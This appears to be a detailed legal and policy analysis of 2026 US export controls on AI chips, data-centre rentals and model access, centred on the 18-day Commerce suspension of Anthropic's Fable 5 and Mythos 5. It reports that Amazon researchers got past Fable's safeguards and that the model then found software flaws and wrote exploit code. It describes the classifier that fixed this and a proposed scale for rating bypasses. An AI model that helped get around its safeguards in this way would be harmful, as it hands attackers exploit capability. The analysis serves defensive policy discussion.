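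That is a modest but useful amount of computing power for AI training. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same raw speed. On 760 chips, the same work would have taken around five months. Developers of today's leading models use far larger clusters, so the threshold would cover most serious attempts to train one while still allowing ordinary business use and small experiments.

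The threshold is also far below what BIS has licensed for use inside China. Tencent's approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, for example, was about a hundred times as large. The new rule does not ban rentals of that size, but it lets BIS refuse them or attach conditions, which BIS could not do before when the customer was renting abroad.

Operators must add up the access they provide across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and count the total toward the threshold. Two sites that each supply a Chinese customer with 400 H100s would be below the threshold separately but above it if linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines for such customers separate from the rest.

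It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers who each rent a small amount of computing power. BIS describes the control in one place as covering computing power for "an entity" and in another for "companies". The word "aggregate" suggests adding the customers together, and a careful operator would do so until BIS explains. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

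### Later changes, exempt uses and existing services

A seller may not know who will be renting the chips a year after delivery, so the rule makes the data centre operator responsible for later changes in who uses them. If an operator buys chips to serve European customers and later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. This fits existing export law, under which a transfer within a country can include a new use for an item that has not moved.

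BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which are very important to Chinese online retailers and social media companies such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The exemption covers a use, not a type of chip, so the same servers could rank videos one week and train a language model the next. The training would need a licence if it exceeded the threshold, but an operator that rents out whole servers may be unable to see what its customers run on them, and BIS would have even less information.

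Data centres that supplied Chinese customers above the threshold before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS wrote "obtain", so a pending application does not seem to be enough. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which threatens its future chip orders but does not require it to switch off the chips it already has.

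Johnson reported that the 90 days were for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Qualifying shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days.

The table applies both licence requirements to some invented cases.

| Situation | Licence needed under the new rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company receives 5,000 chips at its own data centre in Malaysia and has no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report the sale | The country requirement excludes American companies |
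| The same company then rents 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | That exclusion does not extend to the data centre control |
| A Malaysian operator buys 100 H100s to serve local banks | Yes | The country requirement applies whoever the customers are |
| A Japanese operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No | The rental is below the threshold |
| The Japanese operator rents the developer 500 more at a linked site | Yes | The two sites together exceed the threshold |
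| The Japanese operator runs 2,000 H100s that only recommend products for a Chinese online shop | No | BIS exempted commercial recommender systems |

### The five countries

BIS chose the five countries because of the risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. It described this risk as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and as "unacceptable" in the background section. These are different standards, since a risk can be higher than normal and still be acceptable.

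The requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sales. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand and raise costs for other operators.

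The security argument for the exclusion is that American investigators can obtain an American company's records, as in the Gulf. But an American company named on the paperwork may still be dishonest, as the allegations against the Gatekeeper middlemen suggest. For the exclusion to be safe, BIS will have to check exporters' reports.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but does not need their agreement. By comparison, putting a single company on the Entity List takes a committee vote. The Secretary's power lets the department react quickly when smugglers change routes, but it also makes it easy to add or spare a country for reasons of trade policy, which already seem to decide the fate of the Affiliates Rule.

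In the same rule, BIS restored the licence requirements that applied to several groups of countries, including the Gulf states, before the Diffusion Rule, and removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. It also tightened the rules for foreign factories that make chips to other companies' designs. These factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips that need a licence, and they now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country where AI chips need a licence. This makes it harder for Chinese subsidiaries to order their own chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's, as McGuire had warned in May they might.

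### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

The Commerce Department also plans to monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status for these countries in the American export control system. It will also consider Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion.

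A lower status could hurt a trading country more than the other threats. The EAR sort countries into groups that help determine which licence exceptions exporters can use, so a downgrade could delay ordinary electronics and machine parts unrelated to AI. Import restrictions would need a separate legal basis because the EAR govern exports. The temporary prohibitions resemble the temporary denial orders that BIS already issues.

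The department has promised only to consider these consequences, so none of them is automatic. This makes the threat flexible but hard for a government to plan around. A country could reasonably ask how many inspections or prosecutions it must carry out before the United States stops regarding it as tolerant.

### Legal authority over past rentals

BIS has a strong legal basis for controlling future chip exports according to their use, because it has controlled other items this way for decades. Its power over rentals that began before November 2026 is more doubtful because of its own earlier advice on cloud computing. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that American export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would require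 a licence. Operators bought machines and signed contracts on that basis.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements in the new rule about the legal status of earlier data centre projects "significant but contestable". BIS describes the data centre control as a "logical extension" of the existing ones, since the same Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips. That is a good reason to adopt the rule, because a company can train much the same model on rented chips as on its own. But it does not show that the old regulations covered renting, and BIS would have had little need to extend them if they did.

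Congress could remove much of the doubt about BIS's power over remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power explicitly. Until then, an operator could argue that its use of the chips was lawful when it bought them and that BIS cannot change the terms afterwards, but that argument would probably fail in court after the *Changji Esquel* ruling. An operator that expects to buy more Nvidia chips also has little to gain from suing the agency that licenses them.

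### Costs, choice of countries and enforcement

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises practical concerns about the cost of compliance, the selection of countries and BIS's capacity to enforce the rule.

The cost to a data centre comes mainly from having to identify the headquarters and ultimate parent of each large customer, and sometimes of that customer's own customers. The uncertainty over who controls Megaspeed shows how hard this can be. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and more support for companies.

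The threshold should keep the cost down. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a customer that uses 760 of them all year pays about $13 million, enough that the operator can afford to investigate it. The saving is smaller if BIS adds Chinese customers' use together, because the operator must also check many smaller accounts. The threshold does not reduce the additional burden on companies in the five countries, because the country requirement applies even when they have no Chinese customers.

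The Megaspeed and Supermicro cases give a public basis for concern about South-East Asia, but they do not explain why the list of countries includes Brazil. Singapore's inclusion is more debatable than Nvidia's accounts suggest. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports 2025 statistics showing that Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but that only 1% of the chips are used there. Most of the rest never enter the country, because buyers place orders through Singapore and have the goods sent elsewhere, so the gap is not evidence that the chips disappeared. However, this practice makes Singapore a convenient place to hide a shipment's real destination, because investigators there are used to seeing invoices and goods go to different countries.

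Smugglers can also move to countries outside the list, such as the Philippines. The data centre control limits this problem for rentals, since it applies everywhere. For physical smuggling, BIS can add a country to the list only after noticing the new route.

Enforcement is the most serious practical problem. Inspections and location checks do not reveal who is using the chips remotely. Evidence of who the users are is in the operator's contracts, payments and access records, and a dishonest customer can keep its real name out of them by renting through several companies. BIS has a small budget and must now also review licences for five more countries and monitor data centres around the world.

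BIS has some leverage over operators. An operator cannot escape the rule by deliberately ignoring signs that a customer is forbidden. Large operators also need a new generation of chips every year or two, so the threat of future restrictions gives them a strong incentive to check their customers. That threat will work less well on a company that has bought all the chips it wants or that exists only to supply one Chinese customer. To catch such a company, BIS will usually need help from the government of the country where the machines are.

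### How Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand responded

Malaysia may have the most to lose, with nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the American restrictions, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. He was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services for third parties. The ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it had official details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, so some operators may have had to comply before their government could explain how.

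A deputy minister told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia will also review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). The review could help BIS more than the minister's instruction to comply, because Malaysian officials can examine local customs records and visit warehouses, which American investigators cannot do on their own authority.

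Thailand's central bank expected the rule to have a limited effect if Thai businesses could meet the American requirements and clarify their investments. KSEV Radio's *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that Chayawadee Chai-anant, an assistant governor, said the rule was not an outright ban. She acknowledged that future data centre investment might suffer, and the bank still had to consult businesses before making a fuller assessment. Her forecast also depends on how quickly BIS approves licences.

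Singapore gave the most detailed response. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). The government also defended the country's reputation as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

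Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that the country does not enforce other countries' export controls. But it would act against companies that broke Singapore's laws or used the country to get around foreign controls, and it could help American officials carry out checks there. Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on shipments that are only booked there. He was more worried about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

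It would be hard to decide whether the American threat against countries that "tolerate evasion" applies to Singapore. Its police can prosecute a company for lying to a supplier or to customs, but renting chips to a Chinese company is not in itself an offence under Singaporean law, even if the United States requires a licence for it. Singapore's government began its own investigation into several companies in February 2025 and let BIS inspect Megaspeed four months later, so it would be odd to say that it tolerates evasion, though a strict American official might say so because of this gap in the law.

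Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Supermicro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). That is one side's account, but Singaporean prosecutors would plausibly need American sales records to prove that a buyer had lied about where the servers were going.

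Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on 17 November. They agreed to work on practical arrangements to give users in Singapore "trusted access" to American technology. Singapore's account of the meeting, as Tham reported it, mentioned a shared interest in clear and consistent rules but no exemption from the licence requirement.

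## Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an 18-day export suspension

BIS's November 2026 rule restricted the chips behind a rented service. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had tried to restrict a remote service directly. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide the same day. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful.

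### The release and the shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and blocked many requests related to computer security, including some harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, through its Project Glasswing programme. The law firm HSF Kramer dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, probably confusing it with an earlier Mythos model.

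Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the release of Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June, two days after the release. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

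Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said the government gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m. Washington time, to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. By that account, the deadline came in a telephone call hours before the export directive existed, although HSF Kramer attributes it to the directive. The directive arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

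Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the models, including deemed exports, "until further notice". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported this requirement from a copy that Bloomberg had seen. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The restriction covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and organisations incorporated abroad.

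Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Email addresses and bank cards do not reveal citizenship, and neither does location, since a Canadian engineer might work in Seattle. The company therefore switched the models off for everyone.

The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control covering such employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

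### How each side saw the danger

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not claim that any diversion had already happened.

Officials gave journalists other reasons. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, one said that Commerce acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White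 House had never raised Chinese access with it and that the company prohibits use of its products from China, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Each reason implied a different way to end the suspension. Anthropic could fix a bypass, but only the government could strengthen its own systems, and access by a Chinese group would call for better checks on users. In the letter, Lutnick did not tell the company which of these would satisfy him.

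Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. When the company tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tested, at least eight, could also write the same exploit code, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. At least for these flaws, a Chinese model could already provide what the order withheld from China.

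Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could repeat the tests. A more serious limitation is that the tests cover only the flaws Amazon reported, so they do not show what a more persistent user could have got out of Fable by the same method. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. More published detail supports Anthropic's account, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position.

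Hoefer, a government relations strategist, describes two theories of control that lead to different answers here. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model adds much to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, regardless of what else is available. There is a serious argument for the second approach, because nobody can recall a capability after it has spread. But applying it consistently would have meant also restricting GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models, which Commerce did not do.

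Much of the officials' anger was about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it had put its consumer product ahead of safety. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic say it received no details in the first call, never refused to fix anything and had executives in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The two sides also disagree about whether Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was at a wellness retreat.

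Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. But Commerce lifted the suspension within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Political hostility may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it doesn't explain the whole episode.

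### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, covers emerging and foundational technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user.

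ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, while the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but BIS has used that wording since at least 1996, long before models like Fable and Mythos existed.

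Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be trying to control. Model weights fit the definition best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use Fable, so a control on weights would apply to the company's foreign staff but not to ordinary users.

The government could also try to control the model's answers. The EAR cover some software and equipment for cyberattacks, so instructions for building or using such tools might count as technology. This is probably the government's most promising theory, because the user certainly receives the answer. However, it would justify requiring a licence only for dangerous answers, which most people do not ask Fable for. To ban every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the point in dispute. As the Harvard Law Review notes, Lutnick also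 named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention particular outputs.

The third possibility is to control any use of the running model. The letter had this effect, and this possibility is the hardest to fit into the definition.

There is also an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. If using Fable amounts to receiving it, as Commerce's theory requires, Anthropic had arguably given it to the public three days before the letter. Commerce could answer that nobody outside the company had a copy, but that would weaken its claim that users were receiving an export. The exception would help Anthropic much less with Mythos, which only a few organisations could use.

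On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026) whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they said ECRA requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. If that process must come first, a letter sent about a day after a telephone call is very unlikely to have met the requirement.

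### Is remote use an export?

Even if a model is technology, Commerce must show that people who use it over the internet receive an export. BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud services suggest that they do not. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing power does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. It added that the company therefore did not have to ask customers their nationality, the check Anthropic would have needed to make in 2026.

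The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied this reasoning to programs that customers use on the provider's servers without downloading them. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterwards, thought the opinion completed the guidance for companies selling software as an online service.

The opinions favour Anthropic, but they are less decisive than the industry has assumed. BIS based the 2009 opinion on the facts in one company's request and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. Customers in that case supplied their own data and ran predetermined programs, whereas a Fable customer also receives knowledge from the model. In 2014 BIS wrote that there "may be export of technology" in cloud services even where there is no export of software, but it did not elaborate. The 2014 opinion therefore protects Anthropic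 if a model is software, but Commerce could still argue that cloud access to a model involves an export of technology.

This opening is narrow because BIS has explained what counts as releasing technology. In a 2016 rule that the Harvard Law Review cites, BIS wrote that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access does not count because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable's users see only its answers, and under Commerce's distillation argument, many ordinary online services would count as releases.

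The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have power over remote access. The bill is modest evidence of that, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts about powers that may already exist. BIS's later November rule is at least consistent with their reading, since it did not simply declare the rental an export.

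Other legal routes have problems too. BIS noted in 2009 that a service outside the EAR may still need a licence if the provider knows the service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. That restriction applies even without an export, but Anthropic would rarely know that a particular customer was doing such work.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions law, covers services more easily, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already apply to some cloud services. But the Act protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and it has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Anthropic had the stronger argument about access under the rules as they stood in June.

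### A worldwide ban under a military-intelligence rule

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign national, so the restriction applied equally to a hospital in Britain and a law office in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person regardless of country or use. Just Security also called the order's breadth unprecedented.

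Commerce's best defence is that online users can easily lie about who and where they are. Anthropic already barred customers in China, but an intelligence officer in Beijing could open an account through a company in Germany. If safeguards inside the model had failed, a ban on a few countries might have stopped only the users there who were truthful about their identity and location.

This argument has some practical force, but it stretches the regulation a long way. The letter left Americans free to use the models, and the same officer could borrow an American's account. If the possibility of evasion were enough to extend a rule about a few countries to all of them, the regulation's list of countries would have little purpose. Commerce also had narrower options. Two weeks later Lutnick named the organisations whose staff, including foreigners, could use Mythos, which shows that the department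 could sort users by something other than nationality.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also told the court that losing the model was making the company less viable.

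Legion mainly argued that neither ECRA nor any other statute gave Commerce the power to issue the order. It also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials that the sanctions law protects. Its broadest argument relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers this Legion's most consequential argument and notes that the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs.

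Legion might still have lost, because after the *Changji Esquel* ruling a doubtful reading of "export" or "release" probably would not have been enough to overturn the order. The major questions argument might have had a better chance, because it concerns whether Congress granted the power at all. But courts would have had to apply it in a field where they usually defer to the executive.

No court ruled on the export order. The law firm Spencer Fane reported that Legion dropped its case after international access returned. Anthropic never sued over the order and negotiated with officials instead. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also get faster results by negotiating. Negotiation was probably faster here, since even an urgent lawsuit could have taken longer than 18 days, but it also means that Commerce can use the same legal theory again without a ruling against it.

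### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in person or by video almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote in a second letter that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Quartz (2026) reported that these partners were roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

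The letter removed the licence requirement for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but kept the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed. The partial permission was therefore an exemption he could withdraw. An individual licence would at least have set out who could receive what and for how long.

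Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to Fable the next day. Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, should get Mythos. Officials therefore kept some influence over access to that model after the legal restriction ended.

The technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

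Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, that is awkward for Commerce, which imposed the controls because it thought those safeguards were inadequate.

The new classifier also blocks more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would not expose anything dangerous. If Anthropic is right that the bypass reached only routine defensive work, the new classifier made the model less useful and removed very little danger. If officials were right, it fixed a serious vulnerability, although a persistent attacker could keep looking for another.

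Anthropic also made commitments about its future conduct:

- For models that advance national security capabilities, it will give government partners early access to the models and their safeguards before broad release.
- It will quickly investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
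- It will work towards a voluntary security standard that applies to all leading developers.

Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* treats such promises as conditions of Fable's return, while Anthropic presents them partly as an extension of its existing work. Commerce has not published a list of conditions, so it is unclear whether breaking a promise would bring the controls back.

None of these measures addressed users' nationality, which the letter regulated. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals from gaining access. HSF Kramer reports that the company updated its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data, which might let it block only foreign users if Commerce issued a similar order. But Fable returned to users worldwide. Commerce seems to have used the restriction on foreigners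 to obtain a safer product and closer cooperation, and lifted it once it had both.

### A scale for judging bypasses

The members of Congress had asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to remove the licence requirement. Neither he nor the industry had an agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Anthropic began developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an outline on 30 June.

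It distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks a specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic says no one had found a universal bypass of Fable by then, but expects testers to find some eventually. Under the proposal, assessors would score each bypass on four criteria. The last column of the table applies these criteria to the June case, with the results inferred from public evidence.

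| Criterion | What would produce a high score | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do much more than with other available tools, enough to speed up even experts | Low, on Anthropic's tests of weaker models |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Disputed: narrow according to Anthropic, much wider according to officials |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | Unclear from the public accounts |
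| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known online | Probably low at first, because Amazon reported it privately |

The scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about on 12 June. For example, they could have run the weaker models against the same flaws that afternoon and compared results. The scale would not have settled the dispute, because the outline does not state how the four scores combine or what score should lead a government to act. Anthropic says only that it would start preliminary measures immediately after confirming a bypass in the most severe class, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banking.

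The first criterion also builds the incremental-risk theory into the scale. As other models improve, the same bypass will score lower, even though an attacker could do just as much harm with it. A government that wanted to control capabilities regardless of what other models could do would reject that result. It might also object that companies are drafting a scale that would be used to judge their own models.

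### Voluntary review, GPT-5.6 and later letters

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a different approach to such risks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

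Trump stated in section 3(c) that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Lutnick's letter was not unlawful on that account, because he relied on ECRA and the EAR, but it is hard to reconcile with section 3(c) as policy. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release, and the government imposed a licence requirement three days after release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if reviews are too short to find the risks. The Anthropic case suggests that even a developer that takes part may get little certainty in return.

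OpenAI accepted a restriction on GPT-5.6 without any known order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, the company said it was releasing its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and had told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. As with the partial return of Mythos, named organisations got access first. But because OpenAI had agreed to the restriction, Commerce did not have to justify a licence requirement, and customers had no order to challenge in court.

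Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Commerce has sent letters like Anthropic's to other AI developers. The government keeps such letters private, and this one became known largely because Anthropic had to explain why its models were no longer available. A developer that received one before releasing a model could delay the release, and the public might never learn why. In mid-June, officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had sent, or intended to send, such letters to other developers. Rasser's account of 23 July describes only the Anthropic letters.

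Rasser wants Congress to replace private letters with a review agency that has graded powers. For example, it could require a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass, and reserve temporary restrictions for dangerous abilities whose safeguards users can get past. In an emergency, it would check the claim within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order, which would need a written determination within 30 days. Courts could review the result.

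If Anthropic's account of the June bypass is right, this system would probably have led to a patch while Fable stayed online. If the officials' account is right, it could still have led to a shutdown, but someone other than Amazon, Anthropic or the Commerce Secretary would have had to confirm the evidence. The timetable depends on having enough testers. Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

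## Stolen model weights and AI systems that act outside control

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because both models ran on servers it controlled. Export rules are much less useful in two other situations. In the first, someone outside the developer's control has a copy of a model's weights or has trained a rival model to imitate it. In the second, an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in another country, though nobody has stolen, sold or smuggled anything. The United States wrote an export control for weights in January 2025 and repealed it in November 2026 without enforcing it. It has no export control written for AI systems that act on their own.

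### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the American control list, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would need more than nine months to perform that many. That is about 25 times the chip time DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

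BIS excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded the threshold. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open-weight models improved.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a licence to send covered weights to much of the world, but an exception let companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners store weights abroad without one. The exception did not cover Macau or the D:5 countries, and the facility had to meet three paragraphs of the government's security guidelines for data centres. Microsoft, for example, could have kept a copy of a covered model in a secure data centre in Brazil, while a Brazilian company would have needed a licence to receive one.

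It made sense to put the burden here, since nobody can recover a stolen file. But BIS planned only light checks. The exception required companies that received chips under it to sign a certificate, which the exporter sent to BIS, but it required no such certificate for weights.

BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced abroad. If a foreign data centre used controlled American chips to train a model above the threshold, American rules covered the resulting weights and any fine-tuned versions. Cloud companies had to watch for customers from outside the allied group who were training such a model. They were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights, and could be liable for helping to break the rules if the customer then exported them without a licence.

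Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that open-weight models were exempt. The EAR generally do not cover published software and technology, and a licence can hardly restrict a file that anyone may download. Oddly, though, a developer would have needed permission to sell its weights to one Brazilian bank but not to give them to the whole world. The exemption was easiest to defend while the best open models were well behind the best closed ones.

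Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce it. The control on weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Howard Lutnick did not rely on that control in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

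BIS finally deleted 4E091, the control on model weights, in its November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept other parts of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. BIS therefore seems to have dropped the control on weights deliberately.

### What BIS can still do about weights

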